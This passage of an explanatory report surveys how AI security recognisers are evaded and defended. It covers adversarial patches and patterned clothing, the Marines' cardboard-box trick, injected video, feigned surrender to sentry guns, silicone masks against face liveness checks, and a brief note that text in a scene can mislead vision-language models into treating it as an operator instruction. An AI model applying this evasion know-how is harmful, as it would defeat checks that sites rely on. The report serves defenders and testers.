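The bottom row applies to an intruder who wears or carries a pattern. A mask that removes the pattern also removes part of the intruder, and what remains may not be recognisable. The figures cover cars, cats and chairs as well as people, so the rate for people alone could be higher or lower. They also count an object as detected if the outline touches any part of it. This standard is lenient for a self-driving car but reasonable for an alarm, which only has to get a guard to look.

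Performance on ordinary images again fell only slightly, with average precision dropping from 93.9 to 92.6 on the first collection. Running a detector on so many copies is slow, although Xiang and colleagues reached 25 images a second with eight graphics processors and other speed improvements.

The guarantee covers 22.5% of objects, but patches would not necessarily hide the other 77.5%. In the benchmark of pedestrian defences, ObjectSeeker raised one detector's average precision against actual patches from 32 to 69. The best uncertified defences reached 87 in the same test, but the patches had not been designed to defeat them. On these figures, the choice is between better results on known patches and a smaller guarantee that covers unknown ones.

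The size limit is also a share of the picture, not of the person, so how much of a person a permitted patch can cover depends on their distance from the camera. If someone near the camera fills 20% of the picture and a patch covers a quarter of their body, the patch takes up 5% of the picture, and a certificate for patches of up to 1% does not apply. Someone at the far end of the fence may fill only 1% of the picture. A permitted patch could then cover them completely, and no detector can certify that it will find someone who is completely hidden.

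A second patch weakens the guarantee further. ObjectSeeker certified 18.0% of objects in the full collection against a single 1% patch, but only 5.1% in a trial on 200 images against two 0.5% patches placed on the object. Covering every combination of patch positions also multiplies the number of masked copies, and the benchmark includes no result for ObjectSeeker with three patches.

### Person detectors trained against patterned clothing

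Certificates are weak for people who carry a pattern, so the best results for person detection still come from adversarial training. Li and colleagues adapted it to detectors. During training, their method puts small patches at random places on objects, in the spots where the network is most sensitive, and adds faint changes to the whole image. It reuses calculations from one step to the next, so training takes about as much computation as usual.

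The trained detector did better than all 12 other defences in the comparison when tested against attackers with full knowledge, who used one kind of patch and two kinds of clothing with a pattern over most of the body. The table gives average precision. Its second row shows the highest score for each attack among the ten defences that did not use adversarial training.

| Defence | Patch | First clothing pattern | Second clothing pattern |
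|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Best without adversarial training | 64.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Earlier adversarial training | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Without an attack, the defended detector scored 95.4 on the photographs used for the patch test, slightly below the undefended detector's 96.2. Defences made for patches were almost useless against the clothing. This is unsurprising for those that work by removing a small suspicious region.

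Training on the faint changes to the whole image was essential, although no intruder could make them in front of a camera. A detector trained only on patches scored 35.4 against the patch and less than 2 against either kind of clothing. Larger training patches did not solve the problem and could make it worse, perhaps because they covered too much of the object for the network to learn from.

The result depends heavily on the detector, so a buyer would need figures for the exact one in the product. The same training raised the score of a different detector, FCOS, against the patch only from 53.9 to 58.0. After the same training, a third detector, DN-DETR, scored 56.8 against one clothing pattern but 16.8 against the other.

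Nearly all of this testing was digital, and the clothing appeared on computer-drawn people. Li and colleagues argue that this is the harder test because printing and lighting weaken a pattern, and earlier comparisons of digital and printed patches support this. The detector also found people in patterned clothes in most frames of four videos, but the paper gives no rate. Average precision is not a probability of detection, so nobody can use 60.2 in the formula for a fence to calculate how many intruders it would stop.

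### Attacks that no certificate covers

Adversarial training makes patterned clothing less likely to succeed, but masking cannot certify any protection against it. If the pattern covers the whole person, a mask either leaves some of it in view or hides the person too. Even the computed glasses of 2016 would be difficult to mask, because they are not a small square and a mask large enough to hide them would also cover the area around the eyes.

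The proofs don't cover ordinary disguises either, because a certificate protects only answers that the recogniser already gets right. If someone crawling in the rain scores below the threshold without any computed pattern, there is no correct answer to protect. A certificate also doesn't help against feints like that of the Louvre thieves, which can work even when the recogniser labels everything correctly.

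Injected video gets around the limit because the attacker controls every pixel. If someone feeds in an old recording of an empty fence, the picture contains no patch and nothing else unusual. All 36 of PatchCleanser's masked copies would show an empty fence, so the software would return that answer in the first round.

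## From 2023: Simple disguises, feigned compliance and general-purpose models

An intruder can sometimes deceive a recogniser without computing anything. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, told a much-repeated story about this in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). It concerns a system that DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing to warn a squad of soldiers when people approached.

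### Eight Marines and a robot

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells how a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to give it training data. On the seventh day they tried to touch the robot carrying the sensor without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre that the pair under the box giggled audibly the whole time.

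The story rests on one official's recollection, without a published protocol. It leaves out how the other three Marines got through, how many false alarms the system gave, and how often it detected people who simply walked up to it. Without that last figure, nobody can tell how much of the failure was due to the tricks. Eight misses in eight independent trials would normally show, with 95% confidence, a miss rate of at least 69%. But the Marines used several methods, and some worked in pairs, so this figure doesn't describe any one trick. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what such systems could do in 2023.

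Even so, the explanation is plausible. According to PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box*, Root said the system had learned to detect people walking and that a human would easily have seen through the tricks.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Engineers use the term distributional shift for this problem, in which a model receives inputs that differ from those it was trained on. Training adjusts a recogniser until it separates the examples it has been given, but doesn't determine what it should output for inputs very different from all of them.

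Suppose a recogniser has been trained only on people walking and empty fields. It might learn to give 0.6 points for a tall, narrow shape and 0.4 for legs that swing in turn, and to raise an alarm at 0.5 or more. This rule could classify all the training data correctly, but a somersaulting person has neither feature and scores 0. If the training data had included people rolling and crawling, the rule would have failed on them, and the recogniser would have had to learn something that all these people share.

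The computed patterns of the previous decade exploit a different weakness, and finding them usually takes some knowledge of the model, whereas the Marines only had to guess what the system had been trained on. Many more hours of training data showing people walking would not have helped. Training the system on somersaults would have enabled it to detect people doing somersaults, but perhaps not people using some other trick.

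How easily an intruder can guess which disguise will work depends on how the system treats things it cannot identify. Mimicry theory dealt with detectors that raise an alarm at anything unfamiliar, so an intruder has to look normal. DARPA's system apparently reacted only to what it recognised as a person, so even a disguise as odd as a cardboard box crossing a field could work if it hid the human shape.

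A site can reverse this rule by having its system raise an alarm at every moving object big enough to hide a person, except those it positively identifies as harmless. The box would then set off an alarm because the system could not identify it. A loose tarpaulin would too, and the guards would have to check both.

### Do real attackers compute anything?

The Marines' success fits the argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) that researchers concentrate on attack methods that real attackers have little reason to use. The gradient in the title is the calculation behind most adversarial examples.

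Researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning software looks for phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the software was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to sort. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

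This evidence is incomplete because the 9,000 pages were the ones that the software found doubtful. A page with a well-computed change might have passed as harmless with high confidence and so been left out of the collection. Incident databases have the same problem, since a successful deception may go unnoticed. Apruzzese and colleagues ended their conference talk by conceding that they could not yet prove their claim.

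Their other cases explain why attackers might choose simpler methods. To get spam onto Facebook, a spammer has to get past every layer of a detection system that mixes machine learning with other techniques. The system's response is also delayed, which makes it harder to learn from. In a 2021 contest, participants tried to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winner last, so the number of queries alone is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes.

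Researchers seldom measure that cost in any other way. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks on machine learning or defences against such attacks. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted people's working time.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. It describes recurring problems with these examples, such as attacks that academics carried out without malice and attacks that would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting break-ins to computer networks, still cited Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence that any real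 attacker had used gradients to evade detection.

Nearly all of this concerns spam, phishing and computer networks, where attacks are common. At a guarded site, a rare and capable attacker may matter more than all the others combined. To see when, suppose that a warehouse and a vault each face ten crude attempts a year and one expert attempt every 50 years, and that their recognisers fail against 30% of the crude attempts and 90% of the expert ones.

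| Site and intruder | Attempts a year | Share that succeed | Loss per success | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, crude | 10 | 30% | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Warehouse, expert | 0.02 | 90% | $100,000 | $1,800 |
| Vault, crude | 10 | 30% | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Vault, expert | 0.02 | 90% | $100 million | $1.8 million |

The warehouse should spend its money on stopping crude attempts. For the vault, expert attackers account for more than 98% of the expected loss, although the people working there today may never see one. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore much less reassuring for the vault than for the warehouse.

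Apruzzese and colleagues expect attackers to choose the easiest method that works. An expert who can get in with a cardboard box has no reason to compute a pattern, so the vault need not worry mainly about computed patterns. A site gains most by testing crude tricks first. Computed patterns become more attractive to an intruder as the easier methods stop working.

### When a machine reads surrender

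All these tricks keep the system from noticing an intruder. An intruder can also be noticed but give a sign that calls for a mild response, as the Louvre thieves did with their vests. Guards have always had to judge such signs, such as a uniform, a badge held up to a camera, or stopping when ordered to. This judgment is most serious when an automated weapon guards the site and the sign is surrender.

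South Korea's SGR-A1 is a sentry gun built for the demilitarised zone on the border with North Korea. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes a system with cameras, heat and motion detectors, and software that can spot people up to two miles away by day. It treats anyone in the zone as an enemy, because no civilians are supposed to be there. It can also issue spoken warnings and reportedly recognises surrender motions, such as dropping a weapon and raising the hands. A photograph published by Human Rights Watch (2012) shows a test in which a soldier acts out a surrender in front of the robot. Neither source reports how often the robot recognises surrender correctly, or whether anyone tested it with a feigned surrender.

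Sources also disagree on whether the gun can fire without a human command. Velez-Green cites several reports that it can. Samsung Techwin, which developed the gun, denied this, and Human Rights Watch's caption also describes a weapon that fires only on human command.

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The ban applies if the attacker recognises the surrender or should have recognised it. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an opponent by feigning surrender. This is a form of perfidy, which means abusing the protection of the laws of war in a way that would destroy trust in them if it became common.

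Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, asked whether autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human intervention, could be used ethically if they cannot reliably recognise surrender. Part of the difficulty is perception, because detecting that a soldier has dropped a weapon, left cover and raised both hands is harder than finding the soldier in a picture. Computers have become much better at this since 2015, but Sparrow's other objection does not depend on how accurate they are.

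Surrender signals vary between countries and between types of unit, so recognising one means recognising an intention. According to Sparrow, a soldier who genuinely surrenders intends to stop fighting, intends the enemy to notice this, and intends to make it so clear that failing to notice would be unreasonable. Someone who feigns surrender makes the same movements without intending to stop fighting, so even a perfect reading of posture can't tell the two apart.

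A weapon that always held fire when its targets signalled surrender would be easy to exploit. They could give the signal whenever it was about to attack and start fighting again once it had moved on. A record of who had done this would help only a little, because ignoring a second signal from the same people would require certainty that the weapon had read the first one correctly and that their intentions had not changed.

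### Why neither answer is safe

A system that ignores a surrender signal endangers people who mean it, but trusting the signal gives others a reason to feign it. Suppose that ten people signal surrender at a sentry post in a year and nine of them mean it. Once others learn that the signal works, 27 more people feign it. The share of genuine signals falls from 90% to about 24%, and a system that relies only on the odds would now ignore them all, including those from the nine people who still mean it and are in as much danger as before.

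The acceptable error rate depends partly on moral theory. Sparrow argues that people who judge the rules of war by their results should accept a machine once it recognises surrender as well as soldiers actually do. Those who think each surrendering person has a right to protection should require at least the care we expect of a conscientious soldier, and might demand near-perfect accuracy.

Sparrow considered several solutions. Soldiers could carry radio beacons that signal surrender, which would remove most of the difficulty of recognising it. But irregular fighters would rarely have beacons, anyone who lost theirs could not surrender, and someone could switch one on to feign surrender. Limiting such weapons to attacking submarines or tanks would help more, because these have clear conventions for surrender, but it would rule out a sentry that watches for people on foot.

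A human could also approve every shot. Sparrow objected that communications may fail in battle and that people may be too slow. Communications failure is less of a concern for a sentry gun, which stays in one place and can use a protected cable, but its operators may still be too slow. Velez-Green, who favoured letting such guns fire under supervision, warned that intrusions at several points at once could overwhelm the operators. An attacker could try to cause this deliberately, just as thieves provoke alarms.

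The laws of war do not govern a museum or an office, but most such sites, unlike Sparrow's weapon, can separate the decision to use force from the decision to let someone pass. When a person at the fence raises their hands or shows a badge, the system can hold back any forceful response while keeping the gate locked and the alarm active until a guard arrives. This keeps people who mean the signal safe while giving little advantage to anyone who feigns it. A feigned signal may still draw a guard away from another entrance, so the site needs someone else to watch that entrance.

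Taking charge of someone who surrenders is a separate task. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* divides surrender into the attempt, its processing and its completion. A sentry gun can at most respond to the attempt. Sparrow points out that if no human unit is nearby, people who surrender to a machine that cannot take them prisoner may be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. Their opponents might then come to distrust even genuine surrenders to machines.

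### General-purpose models as guards

DARPA's system was trained on little beyond what a squad of Marines did in front of it over six days. A vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures or video, is trained on an enormous range of images and text, probably including somersaults, people in boxes and people dressed as trees. An operator can also ask it an open question, such as whether anything unusual is happening, instead of giving it a fixed list of objects to look for. Such a model should therefore be much harder to fool with unfamiliar tricks.

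A general-purpose model can still miss most anomalies in surveillance video. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on clips of one to three seconds, cut from two public collections, using 13 wordings of the question of whether a clip contained anomalous behaviour. With a general definition of an anomaly, the model found fewer than 18% of the anomalous clips under every wording, and usually far fewer. It was strongly biased towards labelling clips normal, but when it did report an anomaly, it was right at least 82% of the time.

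Naming the types of anomaly in the question helped most. With one wording, this raised the share of anomalous one-second clips that the model detected from 4.7% to 39.6%. The highest share under any conditions was 53% on one collection and 34% on the other. Longer, more detailed instructions did not reliably help.

That remedy works only for behaviour the operator has thought of. The Marines succeeded because nobody had anticipated what they did, so a system that needs a list of what to look for still has part of the old weakness. However, it is reasonable to supply some of the missing information. Yao and colleagues note that running is normal in a park but suspicious in a restricted area, and a model cannot apply a site's rules unless someone states them.

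The figures are not probabilities of detecting an intruder. A real intrusion may last for many clips, so the model would have several chances to detect it, and a clip counted as anomalous even if only one of its frames was. The model was also small and from an older generation, so the result is weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

*Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models on a simpler task, telling fights from ordinary scenes. Each model described the video in words, and a second program chose the label that best matched the description. Accuracy ranged from 82% to 86%, and false-positive rates from 8.5% to 24.5%. If a camera recorded 100 harmless clips of people a day, even the lowest rate would produce eight or nine false alarms, compared with Aragon and colleagues' typical limit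 of three for an outdoor sensor. Giving the models examples tended to improve accuracy but also to increase false alarms. Benschop and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet reliable enough for complex surveillance without human supervision.

The training data may explain why these models tend to see scenes as normal. *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that they often fail to recognise crime and describe it in milder terms, and notes that ordinary scenes are much more common in their training data than crimes. A broad image collection covers many more situations than six days of walking, but burglaries may still be rare in it.

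Stronger models make fewer mistakes, and many of the remaining ones come from vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

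These error rates do not show how often the models would fail when guarding a fence, because nobody was trying to deceive the models and the researchers favoured questions on which a failure would be surprising. An intruder can also choose when to approach and what to carry, so an average over many pictures is a poor guide to how a model will judge a picture of that intruder.

More encouragingly for defenders, the five best models were right at least once in four tries in every family of related questions, so their mistakes on these questions were intermittent. A site could have the model examine several frames and alert a guard if any answer mentions a person. This would catch more intruders but produce more nuisance alarms, as with two sensors that can each raise the alarm. It would help much less against a disguise that misleads the model in every frame.

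Words in a scene can also mislead models that can read, which was not a weakness of DARPA's system. A model may rely on a written description over what the picture shows, or treat the words as an instruction from its operator. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Benschop and colleagues tested for such errors, so their figures do not show how common they are in surveillance. A site can limit the damage by letting the model add alarms but not cancel those from other sensors, such as fence sensors, which written words cannot affect. But the model then cannot filter out other sensors' false alarms from foxes and branches, which is one of the main reasons to install one.

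## 2023 to 2026: Public tests of whether a face is real

In 2002 Matsumoto wanted the makers of fingerprint readers to test them against artificial fingers and publish the results. Two decades later, US government agencies began running and publishing similar tests for face recognition, with dozens of products and thousands of attacks. They tested presentation attack detection, which checks whether a face is real and is separate from the software that matches the face to a person.

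### What a liveness check measures

The simplest check uses a single picture. Paper, screens and silicone reflect light differently from skin, and a close picture of a screen or print may show its pixels or dots. Software can also look for signs around the face, such as the edge of a tablet or the fingers holding it. Users only have to face the camera, as they would anyway, but a dark or blurred picture gives the software little detail to analyse.

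Video can help expose a fake face because it captures motion. When a real head turns, the nose moves across the cheek behind it, while a flat photograph moves as one sheet. But recording video makes users wait a few seconds longer, and it does not always improve detection. In NIST's 2023 test, Ngan and colleagues ran the same software on videos and on still pictures from the same sessions. With rejections of genuine users held at 1%, the best algorithm for detecting evasion missed 11% of attacks in the stills and 4% in the videos, but another missed 68% in the stills and 81% in the videos.

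Depth and near-infrared checks need extra hardware, so the site has to buy a more expensive reader, but users do not have to do anything more. A depth sensor can measure how long light takes to return from each part of the face, which shows that a photograph or screen is flat. A mask has the shape of a face, so depth alone may not reveal it. Near-infrared light can help because materials that look alike to the eye may reflect it differently.

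A camera can also check for a pulse. Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the skin, which changes the skin's colour too slightly for people to see. A mask should hide this signal. The user has to keep fairly still for several seconds in steady light, because movement and flicker can change the recorded colour more than a heartbeat does.

The last approach guards against recordings by issuing an unpredictable challenge. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes systems that ask the user to perform facial actions, and others that change the colour of the phone's screen. The software can then check whether the face reflects the right colours. If a system asks for three actions in a row, each chosen at random from four, there are 64 possible sequences, so a recording of one sequence has a 1 in 64 chance of matching. A person in a mask is harder to stop this way, because they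 can hear the instruction and turn their head. Challenges also take time, and some honest users cannot see, hear or follow them.

### 82 algorithms on the same pictures

NIST tested only software that checks ordinary colour pictures and videos, without extra sensors or challenges. Ngan and colleagues ran 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations. All 82 checked for impersonation, and 27 also checked for evasion. Descriptions of all nine types of attack were already public, so developers could have prepared for them. NIST did not announce which types it was using, to discourage developers from tuning their software to the test. Afterwards it named only the types that several developers' algorithms could detect well.

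The table gives the share of attacks the software missed when it rejected 1% of genuine pictures. It leaves out four attack types that NIST used only in the evasion task.

| Type of attack | Impersonation, best algorithm | Impersonation, four combined | Evasion, best algorithm | Evasion, four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicone mask | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Printed photo or screen | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
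| The same, tightly cropped | 0.5% | 0% | 6% | 15% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 0.4% | 13% | 6.2% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 10% | 62% | 26% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 14% | 1.7% |

Different algorithms achieved the results in a "best algorithm" column. The one that detected every silicone mask, for example, missed 19% of type 4 attacks. Ngan said in NIST's announcement that some developers' algorithms could detect two or three types but "none caught them all".

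Both tasks used the same 619 pictures of type 4 attacks. One algorithm missed 13% of them when checking for impersonation and 63% when checking for evasion. The pictures therefore contained enough evidence to reveal most of the attacks, but the evasion function did not use it well. A locked door needs the impersonation function, while a camera looking for banned visitors needs the evasion function, so good results on one task are weak evidence of good performance on the other.

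The ranking also depended on the threshold. When algorithms were allowed to miss 1% of type 1 impersonation attacks, the best one rejected 6.9% of genuine pictures. When they were allowed to reject 1% of genuine pictures, that same algorithm tied for last and was scored as missing every attack. It had failed to process 1.6% of the genuine pictures, and NIST counted each failure as a rejection, so no threshold could bring its rejection rate down to 1%.

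Ngan and colleagues cropped the frame and the hands holding it out of the 1,417 pictures of photos and screens to see how much the software relied on context. Four algorithms had missed none of the originals. On the cropped versions, three of them missed 0.5%, 1.1% and 2.8%, and the fourth no longer ranked in the top ten, so it missed about 6% or more. A door camera that captures people's hands as well as their faces therefore gives such software useful evidence, provided that nothing crops the picture first.

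Ngan and colleagues combined four algorithms by adding up their scores, which ran from −1 for a genuine face to +1 for an attack. Suppose the system flags any total above 0.5. If a mask scores 0.9, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, the total is 0.9 and the system flags it, although two algorithms rated it as genuine. If it scores 0.9, −0.8, −0.7 and −0.6, the total is −1.2 and the system misses it, because the three wrong scores outweigh the correct one. A similar effect may explain why combining algorithms made evasion results worse for tightly cropped pictures.

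Elsewhere the combination usually helped, sometimes a great deal. The gains may be smaller in practice, because NIST chose the four algorithms from those that had done well on the same pictures. Combining also takes longer. The four algorithms used against impersonation each took 2.0 to 3.7 seconds per picture on NIST's machines, or about 11 seconds in total if they ran one after another.

### Products in the hands of volunteers

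NIST's test was a technology test, which runs software on stored pictures. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from a scenario test, in which people use a system under simulated conditions, and an operational test, which takes place where the system is in real use. In 2024 and 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security ran two rounds of tests, partly with live volunteers, on products that check people's identity through their own phones. The results of the second round came out in 2026.

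Both rounds divided products into passive ones, which assess pictures already taken, and active ones, which interact with the user or control how the phone takes the picture. In the first round, two active and two passive products stopped every attack, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. One product missed 88% of the simplest attacks, which used screens and printouts, but the median miss rate was 2%.

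Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that active products rejected honest people at rates from 3.5% to 58.6%. None met the Department of Homeland Security's limit of 3%, but nine of the 15 passive products did. The active products took between 22 and nearly 40 seconds. Their average error rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those over 45.

The comparison was unequal because the passive products received well-lit pictures that volunteers had taken under staff supervision, while the active products had to get each volunteer through the whole process. If an active product gave no answer, the testers counted it as a rejection. The figures therefore show how much trouble people had with the active products, but not how much they would have had using the passive ones unaided.

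The second round tested 12 passive products and six active ones, using 645 volunteers and three models of phone. According to Paravision (2026), a company that took part, the attacks ranged from printouts and screens through masks and cut-out photos to methods that needed special hardware or more money. The limit for rejecting genuine users was now 5%. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive products met this limit, but only one, Paravision's, met the limit for missed attacks. The next-best passive product missed about eight times as many attacks as Paravision's.

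The department published the results under code names, and the companies that identified themselves tended to be those with good results to announce. Three of them had these figures:

| Product | Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia Public Security, active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Identy.io, active | 0% | 6% | 18.1 seconds |

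The first two met every limit. Identy.io's product was the only one of the 18 to detect every attack, but it rejected slightly too many genuine users. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that 96.3% of its users were satisfied, the highest share among the active products. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the company's announcement, gives a rejection rate of 3.4% on Android phones, so the 6% comes from iPhones. The product asks for no gestures. It was in the active group because it controls how the phone takes the picture, so its success is not evidence that asking people to blink or turn their heads makes a check safer.

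The times for active and passive products are also not directly comparable, because an active product's time covers the whole transaction, while a passive product's covers only the analysis of a picture already taken.

Another participant, Incode, explains that the published figure for missed attacks was each product's miss rate on the subtype of attack it missed most often, not its average across subtypes. A product that missed none of three subtypes and 13% of a fourth would have a published figure of 13%, although its average was about 3%. Reporting the worst result is suitable for security because an intruder can choose the attack that works best.

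The method can also exaggerate a weakness when testers make few attempts with each subtype. Suppose a product has a true miss rate of 2% for each of ten subtypes, and testers try each one 50 times. The product has a 56% chance of missing at least three of the 50 attempts for at least one subtype, which would give it a published rate of 6% or more.

### When the light or the phone changes

Howard and colleagues, who include members of the laboratory team behind the department's tests, also tested passive products under less convenient conditions. In September 2024, 634 volunteers took pictures with three models of phone. They took some in office light and some in near darkness, both with help from staff. In the third condition, an app guided volunteers through taking a picture by themselves in good light. Nine commercial products, which their makers had set to reject about 1% of genuine users,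 then analysed the pictures.

Howard and colleagues tested whether each product rejected less than 3% of genuine users even on the phone where it performed worst. Seven of the nine passed in office light, four when volunteers used the app alone, and only one in near darkness. One product rejected practically nobody in office light, but in near darkness it rejected 66% of users on one phone, 38% on another and 4% on the third.

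From all the results, they estimated that a typical product rejecting 1.4% of genuine users in office light would reject 2.8% with the app and 5.4% in near darkness. Differences between phones mattered almost as much as differences between makers.

The study included no attacks, so it does not show whether darkness also makes attacks easier to miss. But Howard and colleagues describe how darkness could weaken security indirectly. If honest people complain about being rejected in the dark, the owner may loosen the threshold. The system will then miss more attacks in bright light too, unless it adjusts its threshold to the light. Installing a lamp at a poorly lit entrance would be better than loosening the threshold.

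### Would a person notice the mask?

People are poor at noticing realistic silicone masks when nobody has told them to look for one. Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2017) report in *Hyper-realistic face masks* that airline passengers have boarded international flights in such masks without anyone noticing.

*Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task* describes a test that resembled a guard's work. Fifty-four visitors to the Science Museum in London checked the passport of a mask wearer standing two metres away. When asked whether there was any reason to detain the traveller, 13% mentioned a mask, and another 11% chose disguise from a list of possible reasons. After reading about fraud with masks, 10% still believed the traveller was not wearing one. Some of the other 90% may have answered correctly because they had become suspicious of everyone, rather than because they had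 detected the mask.

People do better when they know that a mask is present. In *More human than human*, Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2019) showed people pairs of photographs, one of a mask and one of a real face, and asked which was which. They were wrong 33% of the time when they had half a second to look and 20% of the time with unlimited time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They also made more mistakes with faces of another race.

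By comparison, the best algorithm in NIST's test missed no silicone masks. The tests used different masks, and museum visitors are not trained guards, so the results don't show exactly how much better the software is. Even so, a site should not rely on a guard's unaided eye to catch a good mask.

This matters most when a guard has to decide whether the software was right to reject someone. Nearly everyone it rejects is honest, so a guard who sees an ordinary-looking face will be inclined to open the door. The guard therefore needs evidence other than the face, such as a staff card and a call to the person's manager.

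Guards are still useful against cruder attacks. They would be unlikely to miss someone holding a tablet up to the reader, the kind of attack that one product in the 2024 round usually failed to detect.

The passport experiment also shows why enrolment needs protection. Only 8% of viewers accepted the mask wearer as the person in a photograph of someone else's real face. When the photograph showed the mask itself, 82% accepted the match. If a false face gets into the stored records, later comparisons will confirm it, so a site should check for masks when it enrols people as well as at the door.

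### What a laboratory pass certifies

Many products carry a certificate from a private laboratory that tested them under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the part of the international standard that covers testing. It specifies how to measure and report errors but sets no maximum error rate, so laboratories define their own levels. Incode says Level 3 at the laboratory iBeta simulates well-resourced attackers with hyper-realistic masks. Identy.io equates iBeta's Levels 1 and 2 with the two easier classes of attack in the Homeland Security tests.

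Tests can use few samples. *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes one test under the standard that used 150 fake and 50 genuine samples from six people. If a product made no mistakes and the samples were independent, testers could be 95% confident that it misses at most about 2% of such attacks and rejects at most about 5.8% of genuine users. Samples from only six people are not independent, so the true rates could be higher than these limits.

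Identy.io's face technology made no errors of either kind in iBeta's Level 1 and 2 tests, but then rejected 6% of genuine users on iPhones in the Homeland Security test. These results need not conflict, because a product that rejects 6% of genuine users would still accept 50 out of 50 about 5% of the time, and one that rejects 3.4% would do so about 18% of the time. The people, phones and software version may also have differed.

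A certificate also applies only to the version the laboratory tested. Incode's passive product missed more attacks than the Homeland Security limit allowed, but the company passed iBeta's Level 3 without an error in early 2026, after two or three months of further work. This may show real improvement, but the two tests did not use the same attacks. A buyer should ask which version passed, on which devices and against which attacks, and whether the maker has changed the software since.

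### From a phone to an unattended door

None of these tests used a door reader, which is easier to defend in several ways. The site chooses the camera and can fix the lighting, which removes the variation between phones that Howard and colleagues found. It can also install depth and near-infrared sensors, which NIST did not test. People who attack a bank through a phone can try repeatedly in private, as *Face Presentation Attack Detection* points out, whereas someone who keeps failing at a door can attract a guard's attention. The risk of being noticed protects the door less if the intruder can buy the same reader and practise at home.

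An intruder at a door also has to get past the face comparison. If the liveness check misses 13% of a certain type of mask, and half of the masks that it misses look enough like the enrolled person, then

0.13 × 0.5 = 0.065,

and 6.5% of attempts succeed. The published figures for missed attacks are therefore upper limits for impersonation at a door, provided that the miss rate itself is the same there. They are not upper limits for a camera that looks for banned visitors, who do not have to match anybody.

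A door is also harder to protect because staff arrive walking, talking and looking elsewhere, while NIST's pictures show cooperative people with neutral expressions near the centre of the frame. Research on masks worn by people in motion is still at an early stage. The *WACV-2026 Workshop On Generative, Adversarial, Manipulation and Presentation Attacks In Biometrics* (2026) included a self-described preliminary study of the subject.

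People at a door also have less patience than people opening a bank account. If 200 employees use one entrance within half an hour, each has nine seconds. At 23 seconds per person, the average for Idemia's active product on a phone, only 78 would get in during that time. The site would need three entrances or a faster check, and people in a queue would be tempted to hold the door open for each other.

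Ordinary use shows a site how often its reader wrongly rejects employees, but not how often it misses attacks. With a thousand genuine entries a day, a month's records contain 30,000 presentations, and every wrongly rejected employee has a reason to complain. A missed attack is recorded as a normal entry. To measure missed attacks, the site has to stage attacks, with enough attempts of each type to support the figure it wants to claim, and repeat the trials whenever the maker updates the software or the owner changes the threshold.

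## 2024 to 2026: Generated faces, injected video and unfamiliar fakes

A site that stages attacks on its own reader can use only known kinds of fake, and the makers of liveness software face the same limit when they train it. An attacker may bring a new kind of fake, or feed generated video into the system without showing the camera anything.

### Why a detector trained on known fakes fails on new ones

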